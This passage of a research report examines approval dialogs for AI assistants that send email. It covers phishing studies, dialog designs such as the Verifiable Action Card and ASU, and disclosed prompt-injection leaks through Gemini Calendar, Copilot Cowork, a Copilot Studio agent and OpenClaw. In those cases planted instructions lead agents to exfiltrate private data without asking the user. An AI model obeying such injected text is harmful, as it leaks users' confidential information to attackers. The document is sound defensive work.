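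Showing the full address removes that problem, but the user still has to know which part to read. Whoever controls the domain, the part after the @ sign, controls where the mail goes. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) found that most participants gave the domain no more weight than the display name or the user name before the @ sign. In *Falling for Phishing* (2021), one participant decided that an email came from their partner based on the display name and an address typed in the body, neither of which proves who sent it.

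*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) tested four phishing emails, two of which came from domains similar to the real ones. Looking at the sender made people less likely to fall for the emails. But across the four emails, participants said 78 times that they trusted a message because the sender seemed known or trustworthy. Many had seen one sender's name before and didn't check the address.

*Presenting Suspicious Details in User-Facing E-mail Headers Does Not Improve Phishing Detection* (Zheng and Becker, 2022) tested whether people detect phishing better when they see only an email's headers, which include the sender and recipient details, than when they see more of the email. Fewer than 30% of participants detected most of the phishing emails, whichever part they saw, and detection was worst with headers alone. Zheng and Becker conclude that people don't recognise the tactics of impersonation.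 If they are right, a larger Cc line would do little to help a manager who can't tell what is wrong with it.

These studies tested incoming mail. Outgoing mail may be easier to judge, because the manager has a specific supplier in mind and the supplier's real address is in the same draft for comparison. But the manager has asked for a routine reply and probably isn't wary of fraud, as someone opening a strange email may be.

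### Three ways an address can look right

The attacker's address in the timber example is a lookalike whose domain differs from the supplier's by one hyphen. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) used similar tricks in web links, including "sharep0int" with a zero, "googie" for "google", and "sharepoint-login", which adds a plausible word. People miss such changes because they read what they expect to see. Software can compare the characters exactly, so a dialog could flag an address that nearly matches another in the draft.

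An attacker could instead open a free email account in the name of one of the manager's colleagues. This address would contain no misspelling. Zheng and Becker (2023), in *Checking, nudging or scoring?*, watched 27 staff at their own institution process email and found no consensus on whether to suspect free accounts in a professional setting. Employees do use such accounts for work, and ODPA attributes several breaches in late 2025 to the practice, so the manager may remember a colleague writing from a private address. Even if the account is genuine, sending the contract terms there would take them out of the company's control.

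The hardest address to judge may be one at a real service that the manager doesn't recognise, such as a document archive where the attacker has an account. The domain is genuine, so checking its spelling doesn't help. The manager would have to know whether the company uses the service and who owns the account. A professional-looking user name such as "contracts" might also reassure them. *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* found that professional user names, and even "no-reply", increased people's trust in a sender.

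The table compares what the manager could learn about each address from four versions of the dialog:

| Address in the Cc line | Name only | Full address | "Outside your organisation" | "Never written to before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike of the supplier's domain | Appears to be the supplier | The extra hyphen is visible | No help, because the real supplier gets the same label | Separates it from the supplier's usual address |
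| Personal account in a colleague's name | Appears to be the colleague | The free email provider is visible | Separates it from the colleague's work address | Separates it from accounts the colleague has used before |
| Real service the manager doesn't know | Appears to be a routine copy | The domain is genuine | No help, because any outside service gets the same label | Shows that the contact is new, but not whether it is legitimate |

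For the timber reply, the label "never written to before" is more useful than "outside your organisation", which would appear beside both the supplier and the attacker. The manager already knows that a supplier is outside the company.

### Whether warnings about recipients work

Several email tools mark outside recipients. LawNext (2018) describes ReplyToSome, which highlights people inside the sender's organisation in green and outsiders in red. According to its Thunderbird page, the MailCheck add-on warns senders when an address in To, Cc or Bcc is outside a list of trusted domains. Business versions of Outlook and Gmail can show similar warnings. These warnings could plausibly help someone who confused two contacts with the same first name, but the descriptions of ReplyToSome and MailCheck don't include data on how many mistakes the tools prevent.

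Google took a different approach in 2009 with a Gmail feature called "Got the Wrong Bob?". According to Zilberman and colleagues, it learned which people a user usually emailed together and alerted the user when the group included someone unexpected. It couldn't help with an email to one person. The timber reply has two recipients, so such a check could in principle flag the Cc address because it had never appeared alongside the supplier's.

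Zheng and Becker's 2023 study is the closest test of a first-contact label. They added a button that listed past emails from a sender. If there were none, it showed a message asking whether the user had been expecting anything and suggesting that they check the domain. Most people in the early rounds overlooked the button until a researcher pointed it out. In the last round, which had only seven participants, most of those who noticed and used it found it very useful. People noticed an orange warning banner more easily, although they didn't read all of its text. This suggests putting a short label beside the address, where the manager can see it without clicking. But Zheng and Becker note that earlier projects that highlighted sender details or dubious domains produced only limited improvements.

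### Predicting an unintended recipient

Carvalho and Cohen tried to detect wrong recipients with a program. They used real emails from 20 employees of Enron, a US energy company whose mail a regulator had made public, and added one wrong recipient to each test message. To imitate autocomplete mistakes, they usually chose someone from the employee's past correspondence whose address began with the same letters as a real recipient's. The program then ranked the recipients by how poorly they fitted the message.

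| Information the program used | Picked the planted recipient |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 40.6% |
| Similarity to past messages | 56.1% |
| The same, plus how often the user and recipient had written to each other | 80.4% |
| The same, plus which recipients usually appeared together and how well similar addresses fitted | 81.4% |

The program identified wrong recipients mainly by how often two people had corresponded, which supports a simple label about past contact. But it failed on the only two real leaks that Carvalho and Cohen tested. It didn't rank the wrong recipient first in any of 100 runs on either message, because both leaks had gone to addresses the sender had never encountered, while all the planted wrong recipients came from past correspondence.

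They then trained the program with some planted strangers as well. It found one of the real leaks in about 89% of runs and the other in 25%. The message it found less often had 44 recipients, four of them new to the sender, and past correspondence gave the program no basis for choosing among those four. The added training also lowered the program's average score on the planted leaks from 81.4% to 76.0%.

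Every test message contained a leak, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Zilberman and colleagues did, using 17 Enron mailboxes. A check based on the sender's own history flagged every recipient the sender had never dealt with, whether planted or genuine. Among recipients the sender had dealt with before, one setting caught 94.6% of the planted addresses and wrongly flagged 39.8% of the real ones.

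Their alternative also checked whether the sender and recipient discussed the same topics with other people in the organisation. For new recipients, it caught 50.7% of the planted addresses and wrongly flagged 40.0% of the genuine ones. That is only a little better than chance, since flagging 40% of addresses at random would catch about 40% of the planted ones. A company's assistant could still use the idea. If the manager's colleagues had written to an address for years, the dialog could show that instead of treating the address as completely unknown.

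There is a little evidence from everyday email use, though it is self-reported. Zilberman and colleagues report that in a later trial of Carvalho's method in Thunderbird, more than 15% of users said it had prevented a real leak, and more than 80% said they would keep it if the developers made a few improvements.

*That Ain't You* (2014) tested a broader check that compares an outgoing email with the sender's usual behaviour. The check caught 80% of attack emails for users with about 200 past messages and 90% for those with 1,000 or more. Attacks might be harder to detect when an assistant drafts the emails, because a harmless draft could also differ from the manager's usual writing. The software would need to learn how the assistant writes for that manager before it could treat a difference as suspicious.

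### When the address is supposed to be new

A first-contact label also appears on many harmless emails. If it appeared on 5% of the emails sent by the organisation in OVIC's case study, staff would see about 60,000 labels a year. Even if all 32 reported mistakes carried a label, only one label in 1,875 would mark a mistake. People who see that many harmless labels have good reason to stop reading them.

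The label is least useful when the user's request involves a new contact. If the manager tells the assistant to reply and copy in the supplier's new accounts manager, the user expects to see an address they have never written to. The assistant may take that address from the thread, where the attacker has supplied it. "Never written to before" and "outside your organisation" would then be true of the attacker's address, but the user would expect both to be true of the real one too.

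Comparing the address with an independent record would help more. OVIC's organisation treats its main database as the single source for contact details. The manager could similarly check the company's supplier records or phone a number from the contract. A new employee at the supplier may not be in those records yet, so the manager may have to phone before approving the email.

Labeling new addresses doesn't help if the attacker can use a familiar one. In the timber example, the hidden instructions came from a compromised account at the supplier. If the attacker can still read that account, a reply sent only to that account would give them the contract terms, and the dialog would correctly show an address the manager has used many times.

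## Dialogs that show the full message and its consequences

In the timber example so far, the purchasing manager could see the attacker's address and the contract terms on the screen. Some dialogs would leave out one or both, and the manager can't object to what they don't show. Three designs from 2026 address this by building the dialog from the action itself. Researchers have tested only one of them on people, who still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

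### What a dialog can leave out

Part of a message can be missing from view in several ways:

- The text may run past the bottom of the box, so that the manager sees the confirmation of the 14th but has to scroll to reach the contract terms.
- The program may collapse the quoted thread, so that old messages go to a new Cc address without appearing on screen.
- The dialog may list To and Cc but not Bcc.
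- An attachment may appear only as a file name.
- Some characters are invisible or change the order in which text appears, so the words on screen can differ from the words the software sends.
- A summary written by the model may replace the message.

Users can scroll or click to see the rest of a long text or a collapsed thread, but that doesn't help if the dialog offers only a summary. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) points out that security researchers have also shown that a dialog can describe one action while the user approves another.

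How much the manager sees usually depends on the product's developer. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten toolkits for building agents. By their reading, nearly all leave the developer to decide how an approval dialog displays an action. Only one, OpenClaw, came with a dialog that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of the text.

### How long it takes to read a draft

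Showing everything gives the manager more to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. A 600-word draft therefore takes the average reader about two and a half minutes, and most people between two minutes and nearly three and a half.

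People spend far less time than that on approval prompts. The table converts some measured times into the number of words an average reader covers. The times come from Yan's simulated day; *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on approval dialogs; and *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment on how people review a privacy policy before agreeing to it.

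| Task | Time | Words at average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on all 18 actions, per prompt (Yan) | 7.9 seconds (mean) | 31 |
| Deciding on ten of those actions, per prompt (Yan) | 12 seconds (mean) | 48 |
| Reviewing a short description of an action (Hossain and colleagues) | 16.3 seconds (median) | 65 |
| Reviewing an action with a full event log (Hossain and colleagues) | 38.6 seconds (median) | 153 |
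| Reviewing a plain privacy policy (*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*) | 10 seconds (median) | 40 |
| Reviewing a paced version of the policy (*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*) | 55 seconds (median) | 218 |

Yan's prompts were short, so eight seconds may have been enough to read them. The privacy policy is closer to a long draft, because it is also continuous text that people must get past to continue. Pacing the policy made people spend more than five times as long on it, which suggests that a paced dialog could slow them down too. But it would add 45 seconds to every review, including reviews of harmless messages.

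People may also overestimate how thoroughly they read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, but interviews showed that practitioners who reviewed a request didn't always read all of it.

Scanning is quicker than reading. Brysbaert cites an older estimate that people search a text for particular words at 650 words a minute, and at that speed the 600-word draft would take 55 seconds. But the manager would have to know what to search for, and is unlikely to look for "termination" in a delivery confirmation. The reply in the timber example is probably short enough to read in half a minute. The long part is the thread underneath it, which the manager has already read and has little reason to read again.

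### Building the dialog from the action

The Verifiable Action Card is a confirmation dialog for agents that operate websites. It takes its information from the web form that the agent is about to submit, and ignores both the button's label and the model's account of what it is doing. It works as follows:

1. The software marks everything the model reads as coming either from the user or from a web page.
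2. When the agent is about to submit something, the software reads the type of action, the destination website, the recipient, the amount, any file and the name of the button.
3. It compares the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. An outside recipient or an amount that the user never mentioned raises the risk level, as does any submission when the user asked only for information.
4. The browser displays these details in its own interface, where the web page can't alter them. The most prominent button is "Deny".
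5. If the user approves, the software checks the recipient and amount again as the request goes out, and stops it if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks, with five models and 293 trials. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no dialog, 72% with a dialog that repeated the web page's own label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% with no dialog.

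A simple program stood in for the user in these trials. With the card, it refused every action marked as elevated risk, so the 0% shows that the software flagged or stopped every attack it faced. The figure would hold for real users only if they always obeyed the warning. With the ordinary dialog, the program followed a different rule and refused only if the text named an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. Some of the difference between 72% and 0% therefore comes from the rules, although Irshad and colleagues say that the two dialogs had an identical user and differed only in what they displayed. The researchers say that a study with people is still needed to measure a catch rate.

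For the timber reply, the card would show that the agent is about to send something, which website it is using, and who the recipient is. It has no field for the body of a message, so the contract terms wouldn't appear. It also might not show both addresses, because the published procedure stores one recipient and replaces it whenever it finds another address field. If Cc comes after To, the manager would see only the attacker's address.

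The warning about addresses the user never mentioned would also flag the supplier's real address, because the manager asked for a reply to "the supplier" without typing an address. Most replies to outsiders would probably carry the same warning. A developer could add the message body and every recipient to the card, but the published version suits payments and web forms better than email.

### Tying the approval to what the user saw

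A dialog can be accurate when the user reads it and still fail to protect them if the action changes afterwards. European payment rules deal with this by linking the code that a customer enters to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same principle to agents in a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up):

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control.
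2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. If its rules require approval, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from the stored call.
5. When the user approves, the phone signs the approval with a passkey, a digital key that stays on the device.
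6. The gateway carries out the stored call once. If the agent submits a different version, the gateway rejects it.

In simplified form, the signature covers four things:

approval = signature(hash of the call, reference number, one-time code, any permission for similar actions)

The signature is therefore useless for any other message. Many existing tools lack this protection. Of the eight toolkits in which Kodathala and colleagues could measure it, three tied the approval firmly to the action and one did so partly. In the other four, the action could change after the user approved it.

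The card also lists every recipient in the title, including anyone in Bcc. It puts values in quotation marks, flags invisible characters, and shortens long text, with a button to expand it. The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the two halves of the system separately. In scripted trials, four kinds of change made after approval always got through when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never got through with ASU. This result is convincing without human participants because it depends on whether the software sends what the user approved.

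The card's effect is harder to judge because it was tested with simulated approvers instead of people. When an agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the dialog showed the agent's description and 3% if it showed the card. The simulated approver in that test compared the card exactly with the user's task, which the researchers acknowledge is better than any person could do. When a simulated approver trusted the agent's explanation, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with the card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%.

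They also used 15 language models as approvers, which caught 30% of attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the card. In one test, which resembles the timber reply, the user asks for a report to go to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to another address. All 15 models approved the email when they had the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and all 15 refused it when they had the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, the rate would have been about 2%.

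Kodathala and colleagues say that these results are not evidence of how often people would catch the attacks. A language model processes the whole card every time, but the reading times above suggest that people often don't. Using a phone instead of a trusted dialog on the same computer made no measurable difference, but no test included an attacker who controlled the computer's display.

For the timber reply, the card's title would show both the supplier's address and the attacker's, and could mark the attacker's as a first-time recipient. The card would also show the message body, including the contract terms, unless the body was long enough to be cut off. The manager would then have to expand it to read the rest, which partly brings back the problem of text hidden until the reader scrolls.

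The gateway builds the card from the tool call, so the card would probably show the original message's identifier instead of the quoted thread, and encoded characters instead of an attachment. To show what recipients will get, the gateway would have to assemble the finished email, display it, and send that exact version.

### Telling the user what an action would complete

A dialog can show an action accurately and still give the user no way to tell that it is harmful, as Zhong and colleagues found with coding agents' commands. In an office example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file is forbidden because its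 contents came from the raw invoices.

Their design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps track of that history:

1. A recorder logs what the agent actually does, without relying on the agent's account.
2. When the agent creates a file or message, the software records everything it was made from. If one of those inputs came from an earlier file, the new item inherits that source as well.
3. Before a consequential action, the software compares its likely effect with the user's instructions and classes it as allowed, a violation or unknown.
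4. The dialog quotes the user's instructions and shows the exact action beside its history. A single sentence states the combined effect, with links to the steps that support it.

The rule for inherited sources is:

sources(new item) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

The new item's sources include all the sources of its inputs. For the invoices, the dialog would show that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer the file to the auditor. The dialog wouldn't label this a violation, so the user would still have to compare it with the instruction to send only totals.

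This is the only one of the three designs that researchers tested on people. Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the dialog, 20 to each. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
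| The same, plus the exact inputs to the tool | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log version, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the ledger as with a short description, and they refused only slightly more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from having the information at all. The ledger's adjusted advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so organising the same facts differently may have made no difference. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either the ledger or the log.

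Hossain and colleagues assumed in this experiment that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test without people, the software identified 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). When it blocked actions automatically, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 in 120 runs to six, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Automatic blocking worked better here than the dialog did with people, although the two tests used different cases. The software detected fewer violations when its record of the agent's steps was incomplete.

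For the timber reply, the ledger would quote the manager's request to confirm the 14th. It would then show that the assistant had used the supply contract to write the reply, and that sending the reply would pass material from the contract to two addresses. This display is the most useful of the three for this leak because the manager could understand the second paragraph without rereading the thread.

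It has two weaknesses in this case. Unlike the user in the invoice example, who had said "summary totals only", the manager never told the assistant to keep the contract private, so the software has no stated restriction to check. The tracker also counts every input as a source, even if the assistant copied nothing from it. If the assistant had opened 30 emails while looking for the delivery date, the ledger might list all of them, with the contract somewhere in the middle.

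### Seeing the message without noticing the leak

Showing the real message in the dialog meets the second of the four conditions for stopping a leak, but it doesn't ensure the third, that the user notices something wrong. With the invented numbers from the first section, if every dialog showed the real message, the share of leaks stopped would rise from 9.7% to only 12.2% (0.9 × 1 × 0.15 × 0.9). If the new dialog also doubled the chance that the user notices, from 15% to 30%, the share would rise to 24.3%.

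In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants still approved 43.3% of harmful requests when the dialog showed the exact inputs, compared with 55.0% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of faithful display, because two-thirds of the harmful requests were recognisable only from earlier steps, and these participants' dialogs didn't include the user's instructions, which a manager would remember.

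A third of the harmful requests were a fairer test because people could recognise them from the action itself, such as a message to a prohibited recipient. People who saw the log, the instructions and the exact action approved ten out of 40 of these requests. With the ledger, they approved seven. Half of all the requests in the experiment were harmful, so these people had more reason to be suspicious than someone answering ordinary email.

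Kodathala and colleagues state this limit. They used a formal verification tool to prove that, under three assumptions, ASU carries out only actions that the user approved. One assumption is that the user decides from the trusted parts of the card and not from the agent's explanation. The proof does not show whether the manager will read the card that way.

### Highlighting information from other sources

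A dialog could highlight text that the assistant took from outside the current thread. In the timber reply, it would show the confirmation of the 14th as normal text, but shade the second paragraph and label it "from the supply contract". The manager could then spot that paragraph without reading every line.

A little evidence suggests that people find this kind of help useful. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked language models' answers against the source passages. They found long passages hard to interpret, and one said that highlighting sentences and linking them to parts of the answer "helps a lot". But they were checking whether the answers were correct, not whether they leaked data. The contract terms in the timber reply are correct, so a label that traces them to a genuine contract might make the paragraph look well supported.

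*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem in studies of people reviewing an agent's steps. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed "reasonable". A label for email should therefore also show who will receive the information. "From the supply contract, to an address not named in it" gives the manager a reason to stop, while "from the supply contract" alone may not.

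Highlighting also takes attention. A good reply draws on many sources, such as a calendar for the date, an order for the quantity and a contact list for the name. If the dialog shades all of these, the contract terms no longer stand out. Reading a 200-word source passage to check a highlight takes about 50 seconds at Brysbaert's average speed. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues rated the ledger as more work than the short description, with average scores of 43.0 and 27.3 on a standard workload questionnaire.

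A developer could limit the shading to information that comes from outside the thread and that at least one recipient hasn't received before. This would leave most routine replies unmarked, but the software would need a reliable record of what each person has seen. It would also make the software's mistakes more serious, because once the manager has learned to check only the shaded parts, a paragraph that the software fails to shade may get less attention than it would in a dialog with no highlighting.

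## Messages and invites sent with no user asked

Even the best of these dialogs can't help anyone catch a leak if it doesn't appear. Sometimes the user is at the screen but sees no dialog because the product doesn't classify the assistant's action as sending. The dialog also doesn't appear when an agent starts work by itself and nobody is there to ask.

### A calendar event that worked like an email

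In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed a way to get private meeting details out of Google Calendar through Gemini. The attacker sends the user an invite with instructions for Gemini in its description. Gemini reads them only when the user asks an ordinary question that makes it check their events, such as whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.

According to Miggo's account in The Hacker News, Gemini then created a new event and wrote a full summary of the user's private meetings in the event's description. In many company configurations, the attacker could read it. The user saw only a harmless answer, which in Miggo's test was "it's a free time slot", according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026).

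Gemini had only added an entry to the user's own calendar, which looks like making a note. But someone else could read the entry, so it became a message without anyone pressing Send. The purchasing manager's contract terms could leak in the same way. Suppose the company shares a delivery calendar with the timber supplier, and the manager asks the assistant whether the 14th is free. If the assistant follows the attacker's instructions, it could write the price and termination terms into a new event on that calendar, where the attacker could read them from the compromised supplier account.

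Gemini already asked users to confirm some risky actions at the time. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published seven months earlier, describes a "user confirmation framework" for them. It gives the example of deleting a calendar event but doesn't mention creating one. A Google paper on agent security that Willison quotes calls for explicit confirmation of critical or irreversible actions, such as large deletions, significant financial transactions and changes to security settings. Neither list is presented as complete, but every example involves damage to the user's data, money or settings, and none involves sharing information with someone else. A new event is easy to delete, but deleting it doesn't undo a leak if the wrong person has already read it.

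Miggo says the target never took any action, so Gemini evidently created the event without asking. Google's later changes are less clear. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 19 January that Google had confirmed the findings and mitigated the vulnerability, and Android Authority mentions only "new protections". These could include asking the user to confirm, or they could be a better filter for malicious text.

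Google could have added a new confirmation quickly. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google controls user confirmations through configuration settings, which it can update faster than it can retrain a model. It controls its policies on "tool chaining" (presumably rules about which tools may run after which others) in the same way. Gavish doesn't link either to Miggo's case. By September, Google said on its Workspace help page that Gemini shows a preview card before it schedules a meeting, but an event with no guests may not count as a meeting.

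Google had also strengthened Gemini after an earlier calendar attack, in which researchers at SafeBreach used an invite to control smart home devices. Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the new attack got around those changes. That is a reason to ask users for confirmation in a way that doesn't depend on recognising malicious text.

A dialog would probably have worked well here. The user had asked a question, so a request to create an event would have surprised them, and they could have refused it without reading the description. That is much easier than noticing an extra paragraph in an email they did ask for. The request is also closer to the separate actions that Yan's participants judged.

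A developer would have to classify actions by who can read the result, instead of by the function's name, for the dialog to appear. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News on a different vulnerability, says that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way to get data out. A simple rule would be for the assistant to ask before writing anything that someone besides the user can read.

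### A message that only the user received

That rule would still have missed a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Microsoft says Cowork asks before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes an exception. When the user was the only recipient, Cowork sent the message without asking, and users had no setting to change this. Willison (2026) drew attention to the finding under the same title on 26 May.

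PromptArmor's test exploited this exception, which sounds sensible because users are entitled to their own data. The user had uploaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions, in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork sent them a Teams message containing images from an outside website. Opening the message made Teams contact that website and send it links that anyone could use to download the user's files. The attack succeeded in all five trials, though with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as about 50%.

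A developer could extend the rule to count any outside website that a message contacts when someone opens it. The dialog would also need to preview the message without loading its images, because loading them could leak the files while the user was still deciding whether to approve. Users could expand the record of Cowork's work to see the steps, but it never showed them the content of the message.

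PromptArmor presents this as a risk in Cowork's design, not a specific bug. It adds that users can schedule Cowork to repeat a task, and that a weekly recap is the kind of task they would schedule. The agent would then send the message with nobody watching.

### Agents that start by themselves

A scheduled agent starts work at set times, and a message-triggered agent starts when a message arrives. Companies can build both in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, they work as follows:

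1. Something happens that the agent's maker has chosen as a trigger. It could be a new file, a finished task or the passing of ten minutes. Microsoft also gives a newly received email as an example.
2. The trigger sends the agent a "payload", a message with information about the event and, if the maker wishes, instructions on what to do about it.
3. The agent chooses one or more actions from those the maker has given it.
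4. The agent carries them out with the maker's credentials, so it can reach whatever the maker authorised it to reach.

When an email triggers an agent, the text that starts it can come from a stranger. The trigger's payload can include both the maker's instructions and the stranger's email, so the model receives them together. An injection can make the agent do something its maker didn't intend. Microsoft's statement that agents "only act based on their author's design and instructions" describes how they should behave.

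In its documentation, Microsoft also tells makers who want an autonomous agent to set up every action so that it needs no user input, because an agent can't continue a session without the information it needs. Makers can review the agent's actions on an activity page, but only after it has sent any emails.

If the furniture company connected such an agent to its orders inbox, the supplier's email could arrive at two in the morning and the agent could send the contract terms a few seconds later. The purchasing manager would find out afterward from the Sent folder or the supplier.

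### What happened when researchers emailed an agent

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test of an agent that any email to its inbox could start. Zenity, a security company, copied a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had featured on its YouTube channel. The agent's job was to read incoming requests, fill in missing customer details and forward each request to the right representative.

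The researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. A second email got them one entire file, which had about ten rows in this small replica. A third got them dozens of customer records in one message, taken from Salesforce, the sales database that Zenity had connected. No one had the chance to approve any of this.

Zenity reported the problem in February 2025, and Microsoft classed it as critical and issued a fix in April. The fix stopped the emails Zenity had used. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix mainly filters out malicious instructions before they reach the agent, and Zenity expects that attackers can find wordings that get past it.

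The test used a replica with the researchers' own data, so it doesn't show that anyone stole records from a real company. Zenity also sells security for AI agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) says that too many reports from security researchers are overhyped, but still calls this one "sobering reading". Microsoft fixed the problem and paid Zenity $8,000 for it, which is better evidence that the attack worked. Microsoft has since warned makers that if an agent chooses both the recipient and the text of an email while it runs, an attacker could direct it to send internal data outside.

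Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two similar leaks that started with text typed into a form rather than an email. Salesforce's form was public and needed no login. Microsoft and Salesforce both patched the flaws. Salesforce also turned on human confirmation by default for its agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, which cites VentureBeat.

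### A summary every five minutes

A home set-up can fail in the same way. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), a reporter installed the agent OpenClaw on a spare computer with a throwaway Gmail account and some fake documents. The agent ran on a timer, summarising unread mail every five minutes. The reporter then emailed it from an unfamiliar address and asked for bank details. About a minute later, the agent replied with a fake bank statement attached.

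Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sent the statement. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before finishing. Nobody was there to answer, so it didn't send the statement. One reporter ran this test on small, cheap models, so it doesn't show how often larger ones would fail.

The question stopped the leak only because each run was separate and the attacker couldn't answer it. The reporter points out that if OpenClaw had been replying on a messaging service in real time, the attacker could have given the confirmation. When an agent runs unattended, the software therefore has to send the question to a particular person, through a channel that the sender of the original message can't use.

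The summary task didn't require the agent to send anything. Without a send function, the agent could still have been misled by the same email, but the worst result would have been a strange summary.

### Four ways to handle the reply

The argument for asking users is that they know what they wanted, but when an incoming message triggers the agent, no user has asked for that particular reply. A manager may have told the agent months ago to "answer delivery queries" without specifying whether a reply like this one should mention a contract. Whoever reviews the draft has to work that out from the thread.

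One option is to save the draft until its owner can look at it. Google offers something close to this in Workspace Studio, where employees build automated "flows". *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) explains that an administrator can prevent a flow from exposing sensitive data outside the company until the flow's owner approves. The request waits on an approvals page. Administrators can also require confirmation for any step whose result is visible outside the company, which is the kind of rule that was needed in Miggo's calendar case. That rule wouldn't stop a leak to an attacker who controlled a colleague's account, because the account is inside the company.

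The owner of a flow may not know enough to review its drafts well. A purchasing manager who built the flow for their own inbox knows the supplier and can open the thread, but someone in IT who built it for the whole purchasing team may never have heard of the timber contract. Approval can also take a long time. A draft written on Friday evening might wait until Monday, and if the software sent it automatically after a time limit, it could go out without anyone having checked it.

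The company could instead send each request to a named reviewer who is on duty. This shortens the wait, but the decision usually goes to someone who knows the thread less well. A reviewer who covers several teams sees an address and some contract terms but can't tell whether the supplier asked for them. Showing the reviewer the whole thread would help, but it would expose private correspondence to one more person. It is probably best to send each draft to whoever normally deals with that contact, if the company has a record of who that is.

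A maker can also restrict what the agent may send. According to Microsoft's documentation, makers can fix an action's inputs when they are the same every time. In Zenity's replica, allowing the agent to email only the company's own representatives would have kept the records from the attacker while still letting the agent forward requests. Allowing it to reply only to the original sender would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker was the original sender. Zenity recommends listing the exact addresses that can start the agent, but an attacker could still start it from a compromised supplier account on that list.

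Fixing a message's wording protects more than fixing its recipient. If the agent can only fill in a date in "We can take delivery on ___", it can't add a second paragraph, and even an attacker who receives the reply learns only a date. If the agent must choose from eight complete replies with no blanks, each message can carry at most three bits of information (log₂ 8), far too little to leak a contract. The drawback is that many real emails need a reply that isn't in the set.

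The last option is an agent that never sends anything. It sorts and summarises the mail, and people write the replies. Google's Studio also limits what each flow can access, so one that only sends Gmail messages can't open files in Drive. That reduces what an attacker can steal, but it wouldn't have protected the timber contract, which was in the mailbox.

| Option | Delay | Volume for the reviewer | What the reviewer can know about the thread |
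|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft for the owner | Until the owner next checks, possibly days | Every draft, in batches | A lot if the owner deals with the contact, otherwise little |
| Ask a named reviewer | Minutes while the reviewer is on duty | Every draft, perhaps from several teams | Only what the request shows, unless they can open the mailbox |
| Allow only preset replies or recipients | None for messages that fit | Only the messages that don't fit | Nobody reads the thread before a preset reply goes out |
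| Refuse to send | Until someone writes an answer | No approvals, but every reply to write | All of it, because they have to read it to answer |

### One hundred minutes a day

Suppose the orders inbox produces 200 drafts a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

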